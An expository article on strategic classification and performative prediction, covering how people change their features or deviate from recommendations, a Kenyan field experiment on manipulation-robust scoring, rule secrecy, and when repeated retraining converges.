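# Strategic classification and incentive-compatible recommendation: how people's responses change the data a learner sees

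## How people's responses enter a recommender's data

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who know something about the rule and can change what they present to it. Incentive-compatible recommendation is the study of advice that people expect to benefit from following. Both subjects combine machine learning and economics, and both concern systems that learn from data produced partly by the people they make decisions about or recommend things to. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, mentions borrowers who open extra credit accounts before they apply for a loan. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe a Facebook user who doesn't click on an interesting post because she expects a flood of similar posts if she does. Some patients refuse therapies that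 their physicians recommend. A learner that does not account for these responses will misjudge the borrower's creditworthiness, the user's taste and perhaps the effect of the therapy.

These literatures developed separately. Medical statisticians and evaluators of social programmes have long distinguished between assigning a treatment and receiving it. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) traces the history of this distinction back well before the first work on online learning. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave its name to the study of people who adjust their features. A single formula shows how the problems are related.

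### One round between a principal and an agent

The principal is the party that sets the rule or gives the advice, and is called the learner when the focus is on how it learns. An agent is a person, firm or program that the principal decides about or advises, and that chooses its own response. The principal's policy, written π, is its rule for turning what it knows about an agent into a decision or recommendation. The log is the stored record that the principal learns from.

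Suppose a public employment office advises jobless people on whether to enrol in a training course. Each person has a private type u, which is whatever matters about her that the office cannot see, such as her drive, her prospects and her opinion of the course. She fills in a form, which supplies her features x. The office then issues a recommendation z, to enrol or not to. She takes an action a, which may not match the advice, and an outcome y follows, such as her earnings over the next year. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) and *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2022) model nearly this sequence, with a private type that affects both the agent's action and the outcome.

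The office stores x, z, a and y. It cannot store u, so the distribution of its log is a sum over all the types that might lie behind an entry:

P(x, z, a, y) = Σ_u p(u) · p(x | u, π) · π(z | x) · p(a | x, z, u, π) · p(y | x, a, u)

The term p(u) is the share of each type among the people who turn up. Treating it as independent of π is a simplification, because an office with a bad reputation may deter some people from coming.

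The feature factor, p(x | u, π), is the chance that a person of type u shows features x when the policy is π. It depends on the policy because people may change their features in response to it. If applicants learn that the office favours recent work experience, some will find two weeks' work before applying.

The policy, π(z | x), is the only factor that the principal chooses and the only one it knows exactly. The policy may be randomized.

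The action factor, p(a | x, z, u, π), is the probability that this person takes action a after receiving recommendation z. This probability can still depend on π once z is known, partly because the information in a recommendation depends on the rule that produced it. Advice to enrol is informative if an office gives it to only one person in ten, but not if it gives the same advice to everyone. The person may also care about later rounds and consider how the office will use the record of her choice.

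The outcome factor, p(y | x, a, u), contains neither z nor π. This assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the action, so advice to take a course can affect wages only by changing whether someone takes it. The assumption can fail, for instance if a letter from the office impresses employers by itself. Where it holds, a randomized recommendation can serve as an instrument, a source of variation in the action that is independent of private types.

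The policy π therefore appears in three places, and the principal directly sets only one of them. Later work calls the whole right-hand side, as a function of π, the distribution map. An analyst who replaces π(z | x) with a new rule but keeps the other terms from the old log is evaluating the new rule on people who are still responding to the old one. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make this point about off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from a log collected under another policy. They split a policy's value into much the same factors, including the probability that an applicant with given original features will show different ones. They argue that an estimate that omits this shift averages over the wrong population.

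### What ordinary learning assumes

Most learning methods get by with a far shorter formula, because they make three assumptions.

According to Vo and colleagues, existing evaluation methods usually assume that the features x do not depend on the policy π, so that p(x | u, π) = p(x | u).

Della Penna uses the term "direct control" for the regime in which the recommended action is assumed to be the one taken, a = z. In practice, many people may not take the recommended action. Ngo and colleagues cite a randomized evaluation of training under the US Job Training Partnership Act, published in 1997, in which only 60 percent of the workers assigned to training chose to receive it, while roughly 2 percent of the control group got training anyway.

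They also assume that nothing unseen affects both action and outcome. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. Suppose the course raises everyone's yearly earnings by 1,000. Half the jobless would earn 20,000 without it and enrol whatever the office says; the other half would earn 15,000 without it and never enrol. In the log, those who trained earn 21,000 on average and those who did not earn 15,000. The course accounts for only 1,000 of that 6,000 difference. The other 5,000 is there because the people who enrolled would have earned more anyway. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

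When all three assumptions hold, the types drop out of the sum and the log has the distribution

P(x, z, y) = p(x) · π(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

in which p(x) and p(y | x, z) stay put when the policy changes. The learner can estimate them from any log with enough variety in z, and then compare policies on paper.

The assumptions are linked. If people always follow the office's recommendation, and the office chose z from x alone (with or without randomization), then u can affect the action only through x, and confounding disappears. Confounding returns when people decide for themselves for reasons that also affect the outcome. Someone who misses the course for an unrelated reason, such as a lost letter, does not bias the comparison. Vo and colleagues keep confounding out of their model by assuming that only outside events, such as an unexpected loss of income, disturb the outcome. They acknowledge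 that in many real settings the disturbance will be correlated with the features that agents choose to show.

Responsive features damage the data in a way that is easier to miss. They change the relation between x and y in the log even if the outcome factor never changes, because the mix of types behind a given x is different. Hardt and colleagues open with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school, to which an ambitious parent could respond by filling the attic with unread books. Suppose half of all applicants are strong students, and 80 percent of the strong students and 20 percent of the others have many books at home. An applicant with many books is then strong with probability 80 percent. If the school starts to admit by books and half the families without many books buy them, 90 percent of the strong students and 60 percent of the others will have them.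 The probability that an applicant with many books is strong falls to 60 percent, although no student has become better or worse. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 article by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, is an older form of this concern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) complain that most recommender research and most major deployed systems focus on optimizing recommendations for one user at a time. They want designers to model the incentives of everyone involved, including creators and advertisers.

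### Four kinds of agent

Agents differ in which factor of the log their behaviour changes.

| Agent | What the agent does | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent | Takes the recommended action, whatever it is | None; the action factor puts all its weight on a = z |
| Agent who changes features beforehand | Alters x to win a better decision or recommendation | The feature factor |
| Myopic agent who deviates | Takes another action when that one looks better now | The action factor, through u and the agent's beliefs on receiving z |
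| Forward-looking agent | Gives up something now to influence what the principal does later | The action factor, through π and what the principal will learn from a; sometimes the feature factor too |

Real people combine these. The same applicant may polish her form, then ignore the advice it earns her.

Podimata distinguishes feature changes that are gaming, such as a pupil switching schools to get a higher class rank, from those that are genuine improvement, such as the pupil studying more. In the formula, the difference is whether y depends on x once u is fixed. Opening more credit accounts changes x but not the chance of repayment, whereas studying more changes x and, through x, the outcome.

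A myopic agent's choice depends on her beliefs. She starts with a prior, the probabilities she assigns before new information arrives, and updates it to a posterior once she has taken that information into account. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) uses the standard method for an unknown success rate, which represents her belief as a Beta distribution over the possible rates, with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. Someone who starts at α = 2 and β = 1 gives the course a two-thirds chance of working. After she hears of one success and four failures, her estimate falls to three-eighths.

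A recommendation is also evidence about a treatment, though less direct. In Ngo and colleagues' model, agents never see earlier results. Each agent knows the recommendation policy, sees her own recommendation z, and takes the treatment exactly when its expected effect, given both, is above zero.

A myopic agent may well follow the principal's recommendations, since "myopic" describes an agent's motive and not its action. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) studies recommendation rules under which the suggested action always has the highest posterior mean reward, so self-interested agents follow every time. A log from such a system has a = z in every row, so its users can't be distinguished from obedient ones. If the principal changes its policy, however, obedient agents keep following, while myopic agents reconsider. Because myopic agents' compliance depends on the policy,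 game theorists who study information design apply the word "obedient" to the policy. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026), a policy is obedient under a given belief if no agent with that belief expects to do better by deviating from any recommendation.

The word "strategic" is used less consistently. In work on classification, it usually describes an agent who adjusts her features to the rule she faces. Cen and colleagues reserve it for users who look ahead, and call a user "naive" if she chooses her best response at each step as if no algorithm were learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) treats looking ahead as something users do to help the system learn their tastes, so it need not be hostile.

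### The bandit and the leader-follower game

The multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. The learner has to explore, trying arms to learn about them, but also aims to exploit, choosing the arm that looks best on the evidence so far.

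Regret measures how well it balances the two. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it as the total expected reward of always playing the best arm, minus the total of the mean rewards of the arms that the learner actually played:

R(T) = T · μ(best arm) − [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that tries every arm equally often for a while and then sticks with the one that did best can keep expected regret to the order of T^(2/3). A learner that drops each arm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough can reduce this to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret would be about 10,000 for the first learner and 1,000 for the second.

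*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) considers a principal who recommends actions to agents but cannot force them to comply. Slivkins notes that if agents always followed the recommendations, this would be just a bandit problem. But exploration burdens the agent who does it and benefits those who come later, so a myopic agent who gets only one turn has no reason to explore.

The other model is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and replies. The principal usually leads by announcing its policy. The agent's best response is the reply that gives it the highest payoff, given its beliefs and that policy. When the agent replies by changing its features, Podimata writes its payoff as the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of the change. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected applicant gains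 2 by being accepted and changes her features only if the lowest-cost way to do so costs less than 2. A forward-looking agent considers many rounds at once. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), it maximizes a discounted sum of payoffs, in which later rounds count for less, and so may accept a loss now for later gains. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the agents can become the leaders if the principal only reacts to what they have been doing.

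*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) defines Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner's losses with those the best fixed rule would have had if agents had responded to that rule. Ordinary regret is unfair in this setting because it judges the fixed rule on features that agents presented in response to other rules. Computing Stackelberg regret requires knowing how people would have responded to rules the learner never used.

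## People who change their features to get a better decision

In the Stackelberg game that Hardt and colleagues study, the principal publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects a person on the basis of her features. An agent whose original features are x may then present other features y, at a cost c(x, y) that both sides know. Her best response, written Δ(x), is

Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

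The model also contains a correct decision h(x) for each person. The principal's strategic loss is the share of people it misjudges once they have responded:

strategic loss of f = P[ f(Δ(x)) ≠ h(x) ]

Ordinary classification error uses f(x) instead of f(Δ(x)). Because h depends on the original features, changing them doesn't make anyone better qualified. The model therefore covers gaming but not real improvement.

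Much of the later work replaces the cost function with a manipulation graph. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow runs from x to x′ if someone who starts at x can present x′. If test scores came in steps of 0.05 and people could add up to 0.15, each score would have arrows to itself and to the next three scores up. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) uses such graphs, and its results depend on how many nodes a person can reach from her own and how many nodes a given node can be reached from.

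### Two thresholds for one score

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with 0.6 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. Raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody raises their score by more than 0.2.

A principal that ignores gaming sets the threshold at 0.60. Everyone who starts at 0.40 or above then gets in, and the rule classifies 80 percent of applicants correctly. In the log, a fifth of all applicants are at exactly 0.60, and none are between 0.40 and 0.60.

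A principal that expects gaming sets the threshold at 0.80. Reaching it would cost people who start below 0.60 more than acceptance is worth to them, so every decision is correct. But qualified people who start between 0.60 and 0.80 now have to raise their scores, at an average cost of 0.5, which is half of what acceptance is worth to them. The total cost is the same as with a threshold of 0.60, because in both cases a fifth of applicants raise their scores at that average cost. It now falls on qualified people instead of unqualified ones. The literature uses the term "social burden" for the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. Here it is 0.25, because the average includes people who start above 0.80 and incur no cost.

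Most real decisions use many features. Hardt and colleagues found that the problem stays manageable if costs are separable, which means that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂(y) is the cost of the features presented, and c₁(x) is a credit for what the person already has. Buying books to impress a school fits this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Changing to an accepted y is worthwhile whenever c₂(y) is less than c₁(x) plus the value of acceptance. The principal's rule therefore affects who gets in only through the lowest c₂(y) among the features it accepts. However many features there are, the principal is choosing one number, as in the score example.

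Without that structure, even approximating the best rule closely can be intractable. Hardt and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard for general costs, which means no known algorithm can do it in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A principal might settle for a rule that no small change would improve, but according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding even such a local optimum takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

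### A field experiment in Kenya

All of this assumes that the costs of changing features are known. In 2019 and January 2020, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025) measured these costs, then tested a rule built on the measurements against people who could earn money by gaming it. They know of no earlier experiment of this kind. They modeled it on digital credit, in which an app decides on small loans from the way an applicant uses her phone. By a 2018 estimate, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Lenders already had reason to worry about gaming. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, taken $30,000 in one day and vanished.

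Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people directly. They deployed it to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and offered each user a weekly "challenge" with a small reward.

In control weeks the reward did not depend on behaviour, so the app recorded how each person normally used her phone. In other weeks it offered a randomly chosen amount for one particular behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent after 6pm. The researchers estimated the cost of changing a behaviour from how much people changed it for a given reward. They assumed that a change of d units costs ½·c·d², which implies that a person who earns β per unit changes the behaviour by β/c. They estimated that one cent per unit would lead a typical participant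 to send about 29 extra texts a week, but to make only two extra calls. Incoming calls were even harder to change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th.

These differences between people make the counts less informative. If everyone sent exactly 29 extra texts, the principal could subtract 29 from every count and lose no information, much as a threshold of 0.80 cancels a move of 0.2 that everyone can make. When some people move further than others, a high count may mean that someone is the kind of person the principal is looking for, or only that they are good at gaming.

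Ordinary regression chooses a constant α and weights β to minimize the average of (y − α − β·x)², where x is a person's natural behaviour and y is the payment that the principal would like to make to her. The robust estimator minimizes the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

in which C is the matrix of manipulation costs and C⁻¹β is the change in behaviour that the weights themselves will cause. The estimator also averages over the estimated spread of gaming ability. Putting weight on an easily changed behaviour now makes the behaviour itself less informative, and the estimator takes that into account. It doesn't always lower such weights. If the people who game most easily are also the ones the principal wants to pay, gaming is itself a useful signal, and the weight can go up.

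The researchers compared this method with LASSO, a standard form of regression that drops weak predictors, and limited both to three behaviours so that participants could read the rule on a small screen. To reward people who looked like high earners, the LASSO rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text and added 0.07 cents per incoming text. Based on the cost estimates, a typical participant would respond by sending 11 fewer texts. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call and had no separate rate for incoming texts. It deducted only 0.11 cents per outgoing text, plus 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

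Ball (2019) had reached a similar conclusion in theory. In his model, the scoring rule that leads to the most accurate decisions underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others to keep the score right on average. The decision-maker also does better seeing only this score than seeing all the features. A decision-maker who saw the features would be tempted to use them fully after people had responded, and people would expect this and distort them more.

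In the last phase of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a rule and to either secrecy or disclosure. Under secrecy, a participant learned only that she could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified her as, for example, a high earner. Under disclosure, she also saw the formula, with sliders to calculate what she would earn. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual characteristics, pooled over all the characteristics it predicted.

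| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule (LASSO) | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. A principal that switched to the robust rule and disclosed it would lose 9.3 percent. Both figures are relative to keeping the standard rule secret; relative to keeping the robust rule secret, the loss is 11 percent. The standard errors are large, at 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, and the estimates have changed with revisions to the analysis. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported 23 and about 8 percent, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17 and 6 percent.

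A check in the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* makes the 23 percent look less secure. Some participants had earlier earned money for changing the same behaviours that their final rule rewarded, and they may have learned from it. Among those who had not, the robust rule still did better under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error when it was kept secret was $5.12, with a standard error of 0.45, so there is no sign in this group that disclosure made it less accurate. The robust rule's advantage once people know the formula seems firmer than any particular figure for the accuracy lost through transparency.

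That advantage appears in the pooled results, but for income alone the difference was not statistically significant, and phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income. The behavioural model also greatly overestimated the standard rule's error under disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suspect that their method works mainly by avoiding behaviours that are prone to gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates. They also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs, at 0.30. In simulation, a rule trained on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

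### People who do not respond, or respond wrongly

Payments in Kenya rose gradually with behaviour. Accept-or-reject decisions create sharper incentives because a near miss earns nothing, so the standard model predicts that people will cluster at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, cite data in which this pattern is missing. A 2003 dataset of FICO scores, which are American credit scores from 300 to 850, shows no visible jump at 620, then a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just short of a rounding point could gain a lot from a few fake reviews, but a 2012 study found no significant jump there either.

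One of their cases does have the jump. In New York's high school exit exams, scores used to bunch just above the pass marks, because the teachers who did the grading pushed pupils over. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Teachers knew the rule exactly and had exact control of the score. Borrowers and restaurant owners rarely have either. (Lenders also use different cutoffs and look at other things besides the score, which would blur any pile in the FICO data.)

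The best threshold depends on how many people respond to it. Suppose that a quarter of applicants in the score example never change their scores. A threshold of 0.80 is still the best available, but it now rejects the qualified non-responders between 0.60 and 0.80, who make up 5 percent of all applicants. If three quarters never respond, the best threshold is 0.60, and the errors, again 5 percent of all applicants, are unqualified people who gamed their scores to get in. If half respond, every threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 misclassifies 10 percent of applicants. A principal that assumes everyone games when most people don't will set the threshold too high and reject many qualified applicants.

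When some people don't respond, the principal also has no rule that is the best one for the data it produces. If everyone responds, a threshold of 0.80 is the best one for the resulting log, because nobody is left between 0.60 and 0.80. With a few non-responders, the log contains qualified people at 0.70 whom the rule turned away, so a learner fitting the log would lower the threshold. At 0.60, unqualified people would pile up at the threshold, and the learner would raise it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in the standard model, no such self-consistent rule exists if any positive fraction of people, chosen at random, fail to respond. This matters most to principals that retrain repeatedly.

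People who do respond may misjudge the rule. In the Kenyan experiment, only 38.5 percent of the estimated effects were in the rewarded direction when participants did not know the formula, compared with 75.4 percent when they saw it. Most of these effects are too imprecise to mean much individually, but together they suggest that people facing a secret rule tried hard but guessed badly about what it rewarded.

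Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person responds as well as she can to a slightly wrong version of the rule, and the error varies from person to person. Some people then overshoot the threshold and others fall short, so they no longer bunch right at it, and small changes in the rule produce small changes in the data. Self-consistent rules exist again, even when some of the population doesn't respond at all. The noise also makes the best threshold less extreme. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, across a broad class of models in which nobody puts more into changing their features than acceptance is worth to them, assuming perfect response, as the textbook model does, leads to the rule with the highest social burden on qualified people.

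### Keeping the rule secret

Hiding the rule is the obvious defence against gaming, and it kept errors down in the full Kenyan sample. Shao and colleagues study the case where people cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as when universities publish last year's cutoffs. In their model, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The decision-maker assesses people one at a time and updates the rule along the way.

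In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the principal's mistakes, either by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by the largest number of original feature sets from which people can reach a single one. The first factor arises because people remember rules that the principal has dropped and keep responding to them. The second arises because people who have to guess the current rule may change their features even when they can't satisfy it. The principal then sees only the new features, which a person could have reached from any node with an arrow to them. If she had seen the rule, she would have kept her original features, and the principal would have observed those.

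These results are consistent with the Kenyan ones. Shao and colleagues prove bounds for the worst-case sequence of applicants, and their agents can learn from earlier rules. The Kenyan researchers made sure that nobody who had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for it. Secrecy probably works best when a rule is new, so a lender can't rely on it for long.

A principal can also disclose its rule partially. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), it announces a set of candidate rules that includes the real one, and agents weigh the candidates by their prior beliefs. In the score example, suppose the real threshold is 0.70 and applicants give equal odds to 0.70 and to an unreachable threshold. Reaching 0.70 is then worth only 0.5 to them, so nobody moves more than 0.1. Exactly the qualified people get in, and the average cost to those who have to move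 is 0.25, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure of a 0.80 threshold. This works only if applicants continue to believe that the principal might use a threshold it never applies. Choosing which candidates to announce is also NP-hard if the prior beliefs can take any form.

### Learning from features that people have already changed

Hardt and colleagues train their learner on labelled examples of people's original features, collected before anyone had a reason to change them. When the cost of changing features is separable, a manageable number of these examples is enough to get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. Having such data is a considerable advantage, because a learner that has to make decisions from the first day gets only the features that people choose to present.

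For that harder setting, Shao and colleagues summarize results from 2023 and 2024 by Ahmadi and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues. These results assume that some rule in a known class would make no mistakes once people had responded to it. The best bound on the number of mistakes for a learner that doesn't randomize is proportional to k·d. Here k is the largest number of feature sets that any one person can choose among, and d is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of cases would force on the best such learner if nobody changed their features.

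To see why k matters, suppose applicants arrive with either a blank form or one of k certificates. People with a blank form can obtain any certificate, while people with a certificate can hide it but not swap it. The right rule accepts exactly one certificate, which the learner has to identify. If nobody could change anything, the learner could reject everyone until it turned away a holder of the right certificate, and that one mistake would identify the certificate.

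With manipulation, people who start with a blank form also deserve acceptance, since they would obtain the right certificate if the rule asked for it. A learner that rejects everyone wrongly turns them away and learns nothing, because they have no reason to obtain a certificate and leave their forms blank. If it accepts blank forms, people with worthless certificates hide them and get in. If it accepts a particular certificate, the next applicant may hold that one and be unqualified, which tells the learner only that this certificate is the wrong one. An unlucky learner makes k − 1 mistakes. With an unlimited number of certificates, the number of mistakes is also unlimited, even though the class of rules is very simple.

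### Content producers and machine-written applications

The agent is not always the person the decision is about. A website owner may change a site to raise its place in search results, and a restaurant may plant reviews of itself so that a system will recommend it. According to Björkegren and colleagues, companies spend many millions of dollars a year adapting their websites to search engines. Changing an item may also defeat its purpose. A spammer can make a message look harmless by removing the link to malware, but then there is no point in sending it. Hardt and colleagues modelled this kind of trade-off when they tested their method in 2015 on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when their assumptions about the trade-off were somewhat wrong and there was little gaming. However, the gaming in that test came from their model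 of spammers, so the later Kenyan experiment is better evidence of how real people respond. In a ranking, unlike under a fixed threshold, the standard a producer must reach depends on what other producers do.

A language model that rewrites CVs or essays lowers applicants' cost of looking qualified. If it halves the cost for everyone in the score example, people can move by 0.4. The principal can restore perfect accuracy by raising the threshold to 1.00, but nearly every qualified applicant must then bear the cost of raising their score. If the cost falls to 1 per unit, anyone can reach the top of the scale and the score is useless. Unequal access makes errors unavoidable at a smaller drop in cost. Suppose half of the applicants use such a tool and can move by 0.4, while the rest can still move by only 0.2. Every threshold then gets at least 10 percent of decisions wrong. The errors at 0.80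 are all acceptances of unqualified people who used the tool, and raising the threshold to 1.00 replaces them with rejections of qualified people who did not.

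## Retraining on data that the rule itself has changed

A principal can set a threshold that cancels gaming only if it knows how far people will move. Without that knowledge, it can deploy a rule, collect new data and refit the rule, repeating these steps for as long as accuracy keeps falling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) works out when this retraining leads to a rule that needs no further change. The paper treats gaming as one case of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

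### Stable rules and optimal rules

Write θ for the adjustable numbers in a rule. In the score example, where scores run evenly from 0 to 1, people at 0.60 or above are qualified and anyone can add up to 0.20, θ is just the threshold. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data z = (x, y) that appears once people have responded to θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss from applying the rule to one person, the performative risk is

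PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the rule and the data. A performatively optimal rule minimizes this risk with both effects included. In a gaming problem, it is the rule that the leader of the Stackelberg game should announce. A performatively stable rule θ_S passes a different test:

θ_S minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_S)

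When the learner retrains, it compares rules on a fixed set of data. A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same rule back.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which can be recast as a loan problem. Suppose a bank forecasts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for a risky group of borrowers and 0.5 − θ for an equally large safe group. (The rates are this high only to keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank charges more interest when its forecast is higher, and higher interest causes more defaults, so the actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. Retraining leads to θ = 0.25, where the forecasts of 75 and 25 percent match the actual rates. But the rule with the lowest average squared error has θ = 1/3. It forecasts 83 percent for the risky group, whose actual rate is then only 77 percent, but the extra interest makes defaults easier to predict, and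 the error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. "Optimal" refers only to the principal's loss. In this example, the bank gains accuracy by making risky borrowers more likely to default.

### A threshold that stops too early

Suppose the learner in the score example starts with a threshold of 0.60. After each round, it compares thresholds in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that would have misjudged the fewest people in the latest log. It keeps the current threshold if no other does better.

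In the first log, 20 of every 100 applicants are unqualified people who have raised their scores to exactly 0.60. A threshold of 0.61 would have rejected all of them, along with one qualified applicant per 100 whose score was between 0.60 and 0.61. The learner therefore raises the threshold to 0.61. The predicted error is one per 100 applicants, but the actual error is 19, because nearly the same people now raise their scores to 0.61. The same thing happens in the next round, but as the threshold rises, a slowly growing share of the people who have to raise their scores to reach it are qualified.

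| Threshold in use | Who has moved up to it, per 100 applicants | Errors in the log if the learner keeps it | Errors in the log if it adds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 unqualified | 20 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0.69 | 11 unqualified, 9 qualified | 11 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| 0.70 | 10 unqualified, 10 qualified | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

In the last column, the first number counts the qualified people at the threshold whom the learner would now reject, and the 1 stands for the qualified applicant just above them. At 0.69, the learner still gains by raising the threshold. At 0.70 it doesn't, and lowering the threshold slightly changes nothing because nobody has a score between 0.50 and 0.70. The learner stops there, with 90 percent of its decisions correct.

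A threshold of 0.80 would make every decision correct, but the learner's data don't show this. In the log collected at a threshold of 0.70, a threshold of 0.80 appears to wrongly reject 20 in every 100 people. If the learner deployed it, those 20 qualified people would raise their scores to 0.80 and be accepted.

Every threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 is stable, so the result depends on the starting point. A learner that began at 0.75 would stay there, with 95 percent accuracy. One that began at 0.85 would reject qualified people between 0.60 and 0.65, so retraining would lower its threshold to 0.60 in one step and then raise it gradually to 0.70, as happened with the first learner.

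### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable rule, wherever it starts, under conditions on the loss and on the map. The loss must be β-smooth, meaning that its slope in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data. It must also be γ-strongly convex, which means that, as a function of θ, it curves upward at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)θ². The map must be ε-sensitive:

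distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε · distance between θ and θ′

The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

If the deployed rule changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss changes by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point shifts by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each refit brings any two starting rules closer together, and they converge to the same stable rule. If it is one half, ten refits reduce the distance to that rule about a thousandfold.

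Suppose a video platform predicts that people will watch θ minutes a day, and the recommendations it bases on that prediction cause them to watch 10 + 0.5θ minutes. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 0.5. If the platform first predicts zero and then retrains repeatedly, its next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20. If people watched 10 + 1.5θ minutes instead, ε would be 1.5, and the predictions would be 10, 25 and 47.5 and keep growing.

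Retraining can fail through runaway growth, but it can also swing back and forth forever. If the loss has no curvature, this can happen however weakly people respond. With a loss that is linear in θ, the best rule is always at one end of the allowed range, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which each refit jumps to the opposite end. A sudden jump in the map from rules to data can also cause endless swings. If a forecast of a traffic jam keeps drivers at home and a forecast of a clear road brings them all out, no stable forecast exists, and a forecaster who learns only from yesterday's traffic will be wrong every day.

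The score example doesn't meet the conditions either, because its loss counts errors and therefore changes in steps, with no curvature to keep the learner near one answer. Its map is well behaved, since raising the threshold by 0.01 changes the distribution of scores by an earth mover's distance of only about 0.004.

### Limits of retraining

Even when the theorem applies, the stable rule may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues bound its distance from an optimal rule by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound is reassuring only if people respond weakly. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculated the gap for a learner that predicts a single number under squared error. If the rule shifts only the mean of the data, retraining finds the optimum. If each unit of θ raises the mean by μ and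 the standard deviation by σ, the stable rule's loss exceeds the optimal loss by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)². If μ and σ are both 0.5, the stable rule has twice the optimal loss. Their model is very simple, but we should expect the spread to grow where some people game much more easily than others, as in the Kenyan experiment.

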